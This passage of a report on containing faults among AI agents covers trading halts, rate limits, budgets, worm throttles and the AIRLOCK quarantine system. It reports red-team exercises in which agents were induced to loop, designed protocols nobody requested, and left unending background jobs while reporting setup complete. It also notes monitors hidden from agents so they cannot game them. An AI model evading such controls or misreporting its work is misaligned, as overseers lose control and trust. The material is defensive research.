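A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. Quoted prices became steadier after each reopening, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and more than 12 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. It drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which no fall has ever triggered.

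This evidence is limited. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had almost no time to watch the market approach the threshold. Only 18 March had the gradual fall that the theory describes. There were also no days to compare with that had an equally large fall but no halt, and the exchanges were assessing a mechanism they run. Still, the difference from China is plausible, because the US thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart and the halts at the first two are short.

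Pausing trading in one security to protect it can also remove information that traders need to price others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, although the market as a whole never fell far enough for a market-wide halt. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders couldn't tell what a basket was worth while some of its shares were paused. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The same could happen in a pipeline if a breaker stopped one agent while the agents after it kept working from the last output they received.

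### The argument from markets to agents

The case for giving agents something like a trading halt rests on five premises:

1. The system moves faster than people can judge it.
2. A number that everyone can see shows when something is wrong.
3. A pause lets better information arrive.
4. Pausing is safe.
5. One authority can stop everyone.

In stock markets all five are at least roughly true. With agents, the answer depends on the fault and on who owns the agents.

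Agents that start sub-tasks or retry failed calls can act faster than their supervisors can respond, as Knight's router did. In the forged invoice case, the company has plenty of time to act but no alarm to prompt it. Harm between firms can also build slowly. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had agreed to raise them. A halt triggered by sudden movements would have missed this.

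The comparison is weakest here because a pipeline has no public number like a market index. An index combines the judgement of many traders who lose money when they are wrong, and everyone who calculates it gets the same result. The company could count how many suppliers change banks each day. If five changes are normal, the count would reveal a forger who sent 50 altered invoices in one morning, but not one who sent a single invoice, because a sixth change would not stand out.

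A narrower signal would detect smaller faults but would also be easier to disturb. The exchanges considered replacing the index with the price of a single fund or future, but kept the index because one unusual order can distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, for example, a burst of orders moved the price of a large S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar accident, or an attacker, could trigger a halt that depended on one agent's output.

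A market pause brings in better information by attracting outsiders. Investors who think the price has fallen too far have a reason to investigate and money to buy with. Nobody outside the invoice pipeline has a reason to check a supplier's bank details, so a halt there would have to trigger an investigation. It would also have to last until the fault is repaired, like a breaker between agents, rather than for a fixed 15 minutes.

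Stopping an agent halfway through work that can't wait, such as controlling a machine or answering an urgent request, could do more harm than the fault. Invoices can usually wait, and few suppliers would notice a 15-minute stop that delayed 30 of them.

Exchanges can also undo some of the trades that a late halt fails to stop. In March 2020 they cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began. A company that has paid a forger can ask the bank to return the money, but by then the forger may have withdrawn it.

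US exchanges can halt the whole share market because nearly all trading in listed shares passes through venues that follow the same rules. In March 2020 they halted more than 9,000 securities in time, and their staff were on a joint conference call before the index had fallen 7 per cent. But CME did not receive the share market's data feeds, so it had to stop its futures trading by hand after hearing the announcement on the call. It was about a minute late each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

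### Agents that belong to different firms

If the company in the invoice example owns all five agents, it can stop them all, but it can't stop agents that belong to other firms. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the invoices and the bank's agent processes payments. The company can stop sending payment orders, but it can't recall an order that the bank's agent has already carried out or stop the supplier's agent from sending more invoices.

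Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. An organisation that governs every agent has what they call unilateral reach over the whole system. Where several organisations have agreed on rules for a shared environment, each gives up that reach. Open environments, such as agents meeting on the public internet, have no central authority, so nobody can order a halt there. A market-style halt suits the shared environment best, because the rules can oblige every member to stop when the operator says so.

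Firms in that position might learn more from Rule 15c3-5 than from market-wide halts. Under the rule, each broker checks its own orders just before they leave, so the check needs no index and no authority over other firms' programs. The invoice company could do the same by putting an ordinary program between the payment agent and the bank to hold the first payment to any changed account until an employee confirmed the change. That program would have stopped the forged payment regardless of the earlier agents' output. It would also avoid Knight's mistake, because the limit would be built into the route that payments have to take. Spending caps for agents work on the same principle.

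CME's safeguard has a similar advantage. It checks what the next trades would do and pauses trading before they happen, rather than after the damage shows up in the price. For a protected action such as a payment, this kind of check is more useful than a signal that appears afterwards.

### Proposals for halts among agents

The most developed proposal is *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They are concerned that many limited agents could together acquire abilities that none has alone. They propose that such agents trade services inside a controlled market, connected to the open internet and the real financial system only through channels that the operator defines and monitors. Every agent would need a registered identity linked to a legal owner.

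Their circuit breakers would respond to measures such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or the rate at which agents create new tools. The market might first raise transaction costs or limit the rate of calls for the fastest agents, and in the extreme case it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full operation would resume only after a person or system had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

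This design answers some of the objections to the comparison. Registration gives the operator the authority that is missing on the open internet, and resuming after a diagnosis suits agents better than resuming after a fixed time. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that stopping an agent is not enough if it has already handed part of its work to others, and they want the market to track every sub-process so that a stop can reach them all. They acknowledge that the agents lose much of their contact with the outside world, and with it some of their usefulness. That contact has to be limited because faults can leave the market through the same channels that make it valuable.

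The choice of signals is less convincing as a defence against false claims, because they all concern the amount of activity or who controls it. They would catch a runaway loop but not the forged invoice. The description of the breakers also gives no threshold values. It doesn't say how fast transactions would have to increase, over what period or compared with what normal level, or which activity counts as essential.

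They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, to make it harder to game. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their exact thresholds. Secrecy should weaken the magnet effect, since an agent can't rush to act before it reaches a threshold it doesn't know. But agents that have been through a few halts might work out roughly where the threshold is, and secrecy would make it harder for their owners to prepare for a halt. It's unclear whether language-model agents would rush to act before a halt as traders do, though one instructed to finish its payments by a deadline might.

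Other work on AI agents discusses the danger of flash crashes more than the use of trading halts to contain them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) presents the flash crash as a case study. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts that case study, noting that trading algorithms probably did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. It warns that autonomous agents would have more flexible ways of exploiting such imbalances and might even set off a crash deliberately. Fernández Ashman and colleagues use the same episode to argue that EU rules on reporting AI incidents should cover failures that arise between systems. They mention legal experts' calls for system-wide kill switches or circuit breakers but do not specify what would trigger one.

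The missing numbers would be hard to supply at present. When the exchanges defended the 7 per cent threshold, they could count 16 days in the daily price record since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen that far. They had also seen earlier thresholds stop trading too readily in 1997 and fail to stop it in 2010. The operator of a new market for agents would have no such history, and would have to choose its first thresholds before knowing what a normal day looks like.

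## Rate limits, budgets and the time they buy

A circuit breaker or a trading halt has to detect trouble before it can act, and reliable signals of trouble are hard to find between agents. A rate limit needs no signal because it applies all the time, so it also slows faults that nobody has noticed. But it only slows them, so someone still has to find and stop them.

### Limits on speed, totals and simultaneous work

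A rate limit restricts only the pace of an agent's actions, for example to 20 payments an hour. A budget caps the total, for example at 500 payments for a whole task, however slowly the agent makes them. An agent can run indefinitely within its rate limit, but once it has used up its budget, it must stop until somebody grants it more.

A concurrency quota caps how many actions can be in progress at once. The payment company Stripe uses one alongside its rate limits, with a default of 50 requests, according to its *Rate limits*. A few dozen long-running requests can fill that quota even if they arrive too slowly to reach a rate limit. Stripe's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* reports that the quota solved a regular problem with users sending too many resource-intensive requests at once.

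Load shedding and backpressure depend on how busy the whole system is. Load shedding drops less important work when capacity runs short, for example dropping reports before payments. With backpressure, an overloaded part slows the parts that feed it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends refusing new tasks once the queue is full, because a queue that grows silently hides the overload.

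### The token bucket

Engineers often implement a rate limit as a token bucket. The tokens in the bucket are counters, unrelated to the short pieces of text, also called tokens, that providers use to measure a language model's work.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, explains the token bucket rule. The bucket gains *r* tokens per unit of time, up to a maximum of *b*, and each action removes one. If the bucket is empty, the next action would exceed the limit, so the software can delay or refuse it.

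Suppose a bucket for payments holds up to two tokens, gains one an hour and is full at 9:00. Two payments at 9:00 go through immediately. A third at 9:10 must wait until 10:00, when the next token arrives.

In any period of length *t*, the bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more, so at most *b* + *rt* actions can take place. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the same bound for network traffic. Because of *b*, a limit of one payment an hour with a bucket of two allows three payments in the first hour.

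### What a limit saves on forged invoices

Let *T* be the time from the first harmful action until somebody has noticed the fault and stopped it, and let each harmful action cost at most *v*. The loss is then at most

(*b* + *rT*)*v*.

Suppose the forger from the invoice example has changed many suppliers' bank details, the average payment is $2,000, and the company takes two hours to stop the fraud. In the worst case, every payment the company makes in those two hours goes to the forger.

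| Limit | Most payments to the forger in two hours | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None except the pipeline's own speed of 120 invoices an hour | 240 | $480,000 |
| 120 payments an hour of any kind | 240 | $480,000 |
| Payments to accounts changed in the last 30 days, with *b* = 2 and *r* = 1 an hour | 4 | $8,000 |

The general limit prevents no losses because the fraud happens at the normal pace of work. The narrow limit works because it counts the harmful kind of action, which is rare in healthy operation. If suppliers normally change banks five times a day, the limit would delay few genuine payments. But the payment program must know when each account last changed, and a forger can avoid the limit by waiting 30 days before sending an invoice.

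The narrow limit also reduces the cost of slow detection, from up to $240,000 for each additional hour to $2,000. But the loss still grows until someone notices, and after a week it could reach 170 payments, or $340,000. A budget of ten such payments, which only an employee can renew, would cap the loss at $20,000 however long the fraud went unnoticed.

Neither control affects the original single forged invoice, since both allow one payment. The bound also depends on *v*, and a limit that counts payments treats a $2 million payment like a $200 one. The company could count dollars instead. In the textbook's version of the bucket, a packet of data uses as many tokens as its size, and a payment could likewise use one token per dollar. With a bucket that holds $10,000 and gains $2,000 an hour, the company would lose at most $14,000 over two hours, and any payment above $10,000 would need a person's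 approval.

Some actions cause harm that a program cannot measure. Deleting the only copy of a database or sending a confidential file to a stranger does its full damage the first time, so a rate limit is little use. Such actions need either individual approval or an isolation boundary.

### What to count between agents

A pipeline offers several things to count, and each limit leaves a gap.

| What the software limits | What this contains | What still gets through |
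|---|---|---|
| Messages | Floods and endless conversations | One false message |
| Tool calls | Repeated searches and retries | One harmful call |
| Model tokens | Long or looping work | An error that takes little text |
| Money | Losses from payments and paid services | Harm without a price, such as a leaked file |
| New sub-agents | Tasks that keep multiplying | One agent that loops by itself |
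| Handoff depth | Long chains and circular handoffs | Many agents started at the same level |
| Writes to shared memory | How many records an agent can corrupt before somebody notices | One false record that every agent reads |

A limit can count the right kind of action but use the wrong unit. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to cause misbehavior in agents that had email, chat and control of a computer. One researcher disabled an email server with about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes. A limit of 20 emails an hour would have allowed all of them, but a limit on stored megabytes could have blocked most of them.

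Money is a natural unit for a budget, but an agent's spending is hard to cap exactly, because nobody knows what a model call costs until the answer is complete. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that reserves an estimated cost before each call and blocks the call if the budget can't cover it. Its cautious default setting reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money that other agents could use. A more exact estimate adds one to two seconds per call. Even the default setting can't guarantee that reasoning models stay within budget, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover.

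Several agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each checks the balance first. Suppose $10 is left and five sub-agents check it at once. Each reads a balance of $10, which covers its $4 call, so all five make their calls and spend $20 in total. When Khan reproduced this kind of race, a shared counter without a lock went over budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that let only one agent at a time check and reserve money never did.

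### Sub-agents that start sub-agents

An agent that can start other agents can multiply a task very quickly. If every agent starts *k* others and the process continues for *d* levels, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ.

With three sub-agents each, two levels below the first agent give 13 agents, five levels give 364 and ten levels give 88,573.

A rate limit of ten new agents a minute would slow this growth but not stop it. The first 364 agents would take about 36 minutes, and a fault that started on Friday evening could produce 28,800 agents in 48 hours. A depth limit of two would stop the growth at 13 agents, regardless of how fast they started. But a depth limit doesn't cap *k*, so the first agent could start 1,000 sub-agents, and it could start a new batch whenever the last one finished. A company therefore also needs a cap on sub-agents per agent and a budget for the whole task.

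To enforce a depth limit, the software has to pass a counter with the task and raise it at every handoff. The same counter stops two agents that keep handing a task back to each other. But an agent can reset the counter to zero by filing the work as a new task, if the system allows it. An ordinary program should keep the count, because an agent may drop or change a number that it passes along in text.

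### Loops that ran on

Many agent frameworks have a cap on how many times an agent may repeat its loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such caps in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and explains that they can fail because developers leave them out, set them too high to matter, or place them where they don't cover the part that repeats.

In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, a function calls the model again for as long as the model's output requests a web search. The function has a command that ends a loop, but it ends only an inner one, so the outer loop stops only when the model's output no longer requests a search. Each round also adds text to the history sent with the next call. The cost therefore grows faster than the number of rounds, and a cap on rounds that looks modest can permit a large bill. If every round adds 1,000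 tokens, ten rounds send 55,000 tokens in total and 100 rounds send about 5 million.

Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects with an automatic tool and confirmed 68 such loops by hand, in 47 projects. That is less than 1 per cent of the projects, but the tool detects only flaws visible in the code. It would miss an agent that has a working exit but never makes enough progress to reach it. The study shows that the loops could run on, but not how often they did.

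Khan catalogued 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026, each with a quoted public report. Eleven cases in the catalogue involved the shared-budget race. That count is approximate, because two people who classified the cases independently agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on their causes. Because Khan looked specifically for overspending, the catalogue can't show how common it is.

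According to Khan, a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices, while *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system of coding agents, reports a runaway agent that used about $15 worth of tokens. *SPOQ* recommends a budget of 50,000 input and 10,000 output tokens for a standard task, with a warning at 80 per cent of a limit, slower service at 90 per cent and a stop at 100 per cent.

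*Agents of Chaos* describes the longest-running case, which a researcher provoked deliberately. The researcher, who was not the agents' owner, told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's chat messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

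The agents used about 60,000 tokens in nine days, or less than five a minute, so no practical rate limit would have caught the exchange. Even the 60,000-token budget that *SPOQ* recommends for one task would have let it run for about nine days. A cap on replies or a deadline for the task would have ended it much sooner.

Agents do not always loop when someone tries to make them. In an earlier attempt by Shapira and colleagues, Ash checked a folder for changes but stopped after about three minutes because it concluded that nothing was happening. In another, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself but ended the exchange after about six minutes. The incident that prompted these tests was not a true loop either, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. This emerged only after the owner had shut down an agent in alarm.

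In a fourth test, Ash responded to a monitoring request by starting two small background programs with no end condition, then reported that the set-up was complete. Limits on running processes and a fixed expiry time would have covered these programs, but a cap on the agent's own rounds would not have, because the programs no longer needed the model.

### What throttles did to computer worms

Security researchers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when computer worms spread faster than people could respond. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed a rate limit that counts only connections to new machines. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently.

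In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) built a program that limits how fast a computer can connect to new addresses. The program stores the last five addresses and lets connections to them through immediately. Connections to other addresses join a queue, from which the program releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections. It stopped the Nimda worm, which tries more than 100 connections a second, within a quarter of a second, after releasing one connection. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second ran for 5.4 seconds and made five. A worm that tried one new machine every two seconds would never have formed a queue.

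The throttle's effect depended on how many machines had it. In a network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes, and throttling a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow it. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it didn't spread at all. The throttle restricts what leaves a machine, so it doesn't stop an unprotected machine from infecting others.

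In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001, to find how quickly a defence must react to keep infections to 1 per cent after 24 hours. If every machine took part, a defence that blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 20 minutes. A filter that recognised the worm's content had two hours, because one description of the worm blocks every copy, while a blocklist has to add each infected machine separately.

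Faster worms left less time to react, and gaps in coverage could let a worm spread no matter how quickly providers reacted. Even when the 100 largest internet providers filtered it immediately, a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red infected 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Those providers covered nearly all the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread through the rest.

Moore and colleagues estimate that Williamson's throttle, if everyone used it, could slow a worm by up to ten times, but infections would still grow exponentially. With a tenfold slowdown, infections that doubled every six minutes would double every hour instead. Growth from one machine to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, so it would take ten hours rather than one. The extra nine hours help only if somebody uses them to find and remove the worm.

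The throttle works best for agents that can contact strangers. Williamson later designed an email version that slows messages sent rapidly to many different addresses. It could slow a self-copying instruction like Morris II, which spread from one email assistant to the next. Inside a fixed pipeline, the throttle would have no new contacts to count, because every agent always hands its work to the same neighbour. The invoice company can still apply Williamson's idea to payments. A recently changed account is like a new machine, and the narrow limit in the invoice example applies only to payments to such accounts.

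His queue is also a useful signal. Fifty altered invoices in one morning would leave dozens of payments waiting, and an alert set at ten waiting payments would reach the staff long before a supplier complained. The rate limit would then reduce *T* as well as *r*.

The lesson about coverage applies directly, because a limit on messages does little if agents can pass the same content through a shared folder. The advantage of content filters is less likely to carry over, because language-model agents often reword what they pass on. Moore and colleagues assume that all copies of a worm look alike, and note that if every copy differed, a filter would do no better than a blocklist. The false account number in the invoice example is an exception, since every copy must be exact for the forger to receive the money.

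### Delayed work, shared quotas and refused calls

A limit strict enough to contain a fault will sometimes delay healthy work. If a bank closes and 40 suppliers move their accounts in the same week, the narrow payment limit could release two payments at once and the last one 38 hours later. Staff would need a way to exempt changes they have confirmed by telephone. Twycross and Williamson delayed connections instead of dropping them because a short delay to a legitimate connection often goes unnoticed. They received no complaints from the researchers who tried the throttle, but the trial was preliminary.

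Agents that share a rate limit can also starve one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends one token bucket for all agents that share an account with a model provider. This keeps the group within the provider's limit, but one looping agent can use nearly all of it. Suppose five agents share 100,000 model tokens a minute and one of them takes 90,000. The other four have 2,500 each, and to their users the whole pipeline seems to have failed. A separate limit of 20,000 for each agent would contain the loop, but some capacity would sit idle when some agents have little to do.

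The guide also suggests priority queues, which put requests from waiting users ahead of batch work. These protect users from a runaway batch job. But a runaway agent in the high-priority queue could delay everything else, including the invoice pipeline if the company classes that pipeline as batch work.

Refused calls create more work. The virus throttle counts each retry as another attempt, so a program that keeps retrying fills the queue faster. When an agent's call is refused, the refusal usually enters the model's context as text, and the model uses more tokens to read it and decide what to do. An agent that hits a rate limit on one tool can therefore use up its token budget without getting any work done, while retries also multiply across layers. Stripe contrasts programs that keep sending requests until the service refuses them with programs that run a fixed number of jobs to work through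 a queue. Agents are better off with the queue, provided that ordinary software manages it and calls the model again only when a result is ready.

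## Containing a fault that other agents have already read

A rate limit gives more time to find a fault, but other agents may read the faulty output first. Zhan and colleagues measured how far a fault spreads in a small smart-home service. A planning agent wrote a device schedule with one wrong entry. An assistant, which answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp, read the schedule and kept it in memory. A third agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. In a typical run, an alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of the service's 81 tasks depended on the schedule, and the assistant had sent 7 wrong lamp commands and would send another 13 if nobody intervened.

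Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the 13, because the assistant no longer needed the planner. Blocking every device prevented all 13 but also stopped the third agent's 10 harmless commands.

Cancelling queued actions would have helped little. In seven other workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented when a late alert arrived. The agents had issued only one of them, and the other 75 would come from later work.

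### Quarantine, rollback and compensation

Quarantine isolates suspect outputs, and the agents that have read them, so that they can't affect anything else, but it doesn't repair damage already done. Rollback returns the system to a state saved before the fault and reruns the work from there. Compensation takes a new action to offset the old one, such as refunding a wrong charge, without restoring an earlier state.

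In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a systematic form of compensation for databases. A saga splits a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating step *C*. If the fourth step fails, the software runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, in that order.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to language-model agents. In its main example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the software cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, so the agents replan only the affected part of the trip.

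The software stores booking numbers and cancellation terms outside the model, because models lose track of such details. Chang and Geng illustrate this with a puzzle where a family must cook Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m. and somebody must always watch the oven. When one traveller's flight was three hours late, Claude 3.7 wrote a new schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions it broke were all still in its context. A model might lose track of a booking it has to cancel in the same way. The experiments, from March 2025, used planning puzzles rather than real bookings, so they can't show how reliably agents compensate in practice.

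A saga compensates for completed steps when a later step fails. Every step in the forged-invoice pipeline succeeds, so a saga would not help there unless something else detected the problem. Other work can also read a step's result before the saga reverses it, as later payments would read the supplier's record.

Compensation often leaves some loss, such as an airline's cancellation fee, and some actions have no compensation at all. A company can't make a stranger forget a confidential file, recover money that a forger has withdrawn and spent, or take back an answer that a user has acted on. Rollback can't undo these actions either, so they have to be stopped before they happen. Rollback also adds a risk, because running the work again may repeat outside actions that were correct the first time.

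### How AIRLOCK finds the work a fault has reached

Zhan and colleagues built AIRLOCK to stop such actions without stopping everything else. It runs on EdgeCitadel, their own runtime, which is the software that starts the agents and carries their messages. Every site (a computer or a logical division of one) runs an EdgeCitadel program that all messages, shared files and outside actions must pass through. The agents never hold the passwords for devices or accounts.

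At each step down the delegation tree, the parent task's permissions and the administrator's policy for the receiving agent both limit the new task:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

The site's program can also pause one task, hold one message or withdraw one permission, so an operator doesn't have to stop a whole branch.

The tree shows which agent delegated work to which, but an agent in one branch can read a file that came from another. Each site therefore logs every read and write, and a central coordinator joins the logs into a provenance record. When an alert flags a faulty output, AIRLOCK uses the record to find each task that read the output, whatever that task produced afterwards, and the tasks that read those products in turn. A task that read an earlier, correct version of the same file is not tainted.

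In the invoice pipeline, the trace would cover everything the forgery affected, including any later payment that used the false record. It would leave out other suppliers' invoices, provided each invoice gets a fresh context. AIRLOCK treats consecutive tasks in one conversation as linked, so if the payment agent handled all its invoices in one conversation, a single forged one would taint every payment after it.

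The record shows everything an agent has read, some of which may not have influenced its work. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, AIRLOCK assumes the task used all of them. If the matching agent took its quantities from the form that held the false account number, AIRLOCK would mark its work as tainted even though the quantities are genuine. In a trial with three coding assistants revising a document together, a faulty copy of the document store supplied outdated text three times, and AIRLOCK marked 11 of the 22 entries on the assistants' shared board as tainted.

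AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine, which pauses every tainted task, stops the task from sending anything, and holds its outputs and pending actions. Quarantine needs no calculation beyond the trace, but it also stops any useful work the tainted agents were doing.

### The cheapest set of switches

The alternative, which Zhan and colleagues call the optimised cut, lets tainted work continue as long as it can't reach a protected action. AIRLOCK draws a graph of the work in progress, with routes from the tainted tasks to the protected actions, and looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of switches with the lowest total weight that closes every route.

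Suppose the forger's account number is in a supplier's record and two agents have read it, one for invoices and one for refunds. Both send payment orders to a payment agent, the only agent that can reach the bank. The invoice agent also tells suppliers when to expect their money, which is not a protected action. The graph has two routes to the bank:

- record → invoice agent → payment agent → bank
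- record → refund agent → payment agent → bank

Each switch has a score that estimates how much healthy work it would interrupt. Holding the invoice agent's payment orders scores 4, and holding the refund agent's scores 3. Withdrawing the payment agent's permission to pay scores 9, because that agent also pays unaffected suppliers. The two holds close both routes for a total of 7, so AIRLOCK selects them, and the invoice agent can go on answering suppliers. The best place to cut depends on how far the fault has spread. If a third agent has read the record and can also send payment orders, and holding them scores 5, the three holds total 12, so withdrawing the payment agent's permission would interrupt less work.

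It also depends on time, because a command that arrives after the payment is useless. AIRLOCK counts a switch towards the cut only if

*t* + β + *L* < *d*,

where *t* is the present time, β is an allowance of 50 milliseconds for planning, *L* is the time the site needs to apply a command, and *d* is the earliest moment at which the next step could happen. *L* is 400 milliseconds by default. If the invoice agent's order could reach the payment agent in 300 milliseconds, a hold that may take 450 comes too late. AIRLOCK would then withdraw the payment agent's permission, as long as the payment itself was further off.

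Zhan and colleagues tested the deadline rule by delaying control messages by four seconds. A version of AIRLOCK that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the full version let none through. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the reason for the rule is clear enough.

Finding the minimum cut can be very slow in large systems, because one switch, such as revoking a shared password, may close several unrelated routes. The problem is much easier when each switch affects one agent and the switches are nested, as when pausing an agent also holds its messages. A standard algorithm then finds the exact answer, and in the tests, building and solving the graph took about a tenth of a second.

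### Why temporary holds stay until the sites confirm

Agents keep working while AIRLOCK calculates, and logs from different sites arrive at different times. Suppose the first log shows that only the invoice agent has read the false number, so AIRLOCK lets the refund agent continue. A second later, another site's log shows that the refund agent had read it too, but by then its order may have reached the bank.

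AIRLOCK guards against this in three steps.

1. It applies a first cut and tells the sites to hold new messages and actions from any work that the taint could still reach. If the deadlines are tight, it also places temporary holds on everything leaving the tainted tasks.
2. Each site applies the commands and reports how far its log had got at that moment. AIRLOCK waits until the coordinator has read every log up to that point, updates the list of tainted work and checks that no route to a protected action is open.
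3. It recalculates the cut and releases a temporary hold only if the remaining switches still close every route.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can happen after the second step is complete, if the system meets their assumptions. When they left out part of the first step in a simplified simulation, tainted actions got through in 31 of 400 runs. The proof doesn't cover the interval between the alert and the confirmation. In the main tests, that interval had a median of 0.18 seconds and was at most 0.55 seconds in nine out of ten runs.

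### Tests against the controls in A2A and LangGraph

The A2A communication protocol lets an operator cancel tasks one at a time. LangGraph can cancel a whole run, pause it before a chosen step, or return to a saved checkpoint and rerun everything after it, a feature called time travel. Neither tracks which agents have read a faulty output.

For the comparison, Zhan and colleagues used seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. They planted one fault per run and sent an alert that correctly named its origin, either about a second after the fault or once later agents had started to read it. Repeating each combination three times gave 42 runs, or 18 for LangGraph, for which they used three of the workflows. The workers were ordinary programs that followed a fixed plan rather than language models, so every control faced exactly the same fault.

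A run counted as clean if no tainted protected action happened after the alert. The table's last column gives the median share of the threatened healthy work that finished without anyone having to redo it.

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
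| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | No median given |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, time travel | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

When A2A blocked the faulty output, every harmful action came from an agent that had read it before the alert. LangGraph's time travel typically finished all of the healthy work eventually, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. Repeating an outside action is sometimes harmless, but it can also mean paying a supplier twice.

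AIRLOCK's two modes differ less than their medians suggest. When Zhan and colleagues compared them run by run, the cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work on average than full quarantine, which could be chance. The cut had a clear advantage only under an aggressive fault, in which tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. At the highest rate of spread, the cut kept all the healthy work in each of ten runs, compared with 54 per cent for full quarantine.

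In a larger set of 54 runs, all on EdgeCitadel, a simplified version of AIRLOCK traced the fault and held tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agent. It was clean in all its runs and kept 94 per cent of the work. A version that chose its switches by a simple rule of thumb was also clean in all its runs and kept 100 per cent. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the optimised cut would contain more of the aggressive faults than the simplified version, but they report that it did not. For ordinary faults, then, most of the benefit seems to come from the provenance record, which a company could use without the optimisation.

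### Cutting the links of a flagged agent

Several earlier defences act only on the agent that caused the fault. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network, a program that classifies each point in a network using data from that point and its neighbours. After each round of conversation, the program estimates from the agents' messages how likely each agent is to be under attack. *G-Safeguard* then removes the links from flagged agents to the others for the next round.

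This often worked well in the developers' own tests. In one, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and connected in a star answered common-sense questions while some of them spread misinformation. Over three rounds, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 25 to 74 per cent without G-Safeguard, but only to 29 per cent with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also slowed the spread in groups of up to 80. But when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements.

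G-Safeguard's remedy was clean in only 12 of the 54 EdgeCitadel runs. Zhan and colleagues gave every control the same correct alert, so the runs tested cutting links, not G-Safeguard's detector. The two sets of results are compatible because agents in a discussion read one another again every round, so removing a link prevents the next exposure. An agent in a pipeline may read an output only once, in which case removing the link afterwards has no effect. Wang and colleagues note that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

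GUARDIAN, another system from 2025, isolates the agent it flags. Zhan and colleagues represented this approach with a rule that stops the faulty agent's whole team, and 15 of the 54 runs were clean under that rule. All 54 were clean when they stopped every task after the faulty one in the plan, but this kept only 38 per cent of the healthy work.

### Meeting rooms run by language models

Zhan and colleagues also ran AIRLOCK with language-model agents and physical lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, set the lamps and posted announcements. A separate assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. The researchers corrupted one booking, either when the planning agent first read the calendar or when one room's agent read it. They scored 161 runs on six model deployments. More than half used Qwen 3.8 27B, and the rest used Gemma 4 31B,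 three commercial models, or a commercial planner with Qwen agents below it.

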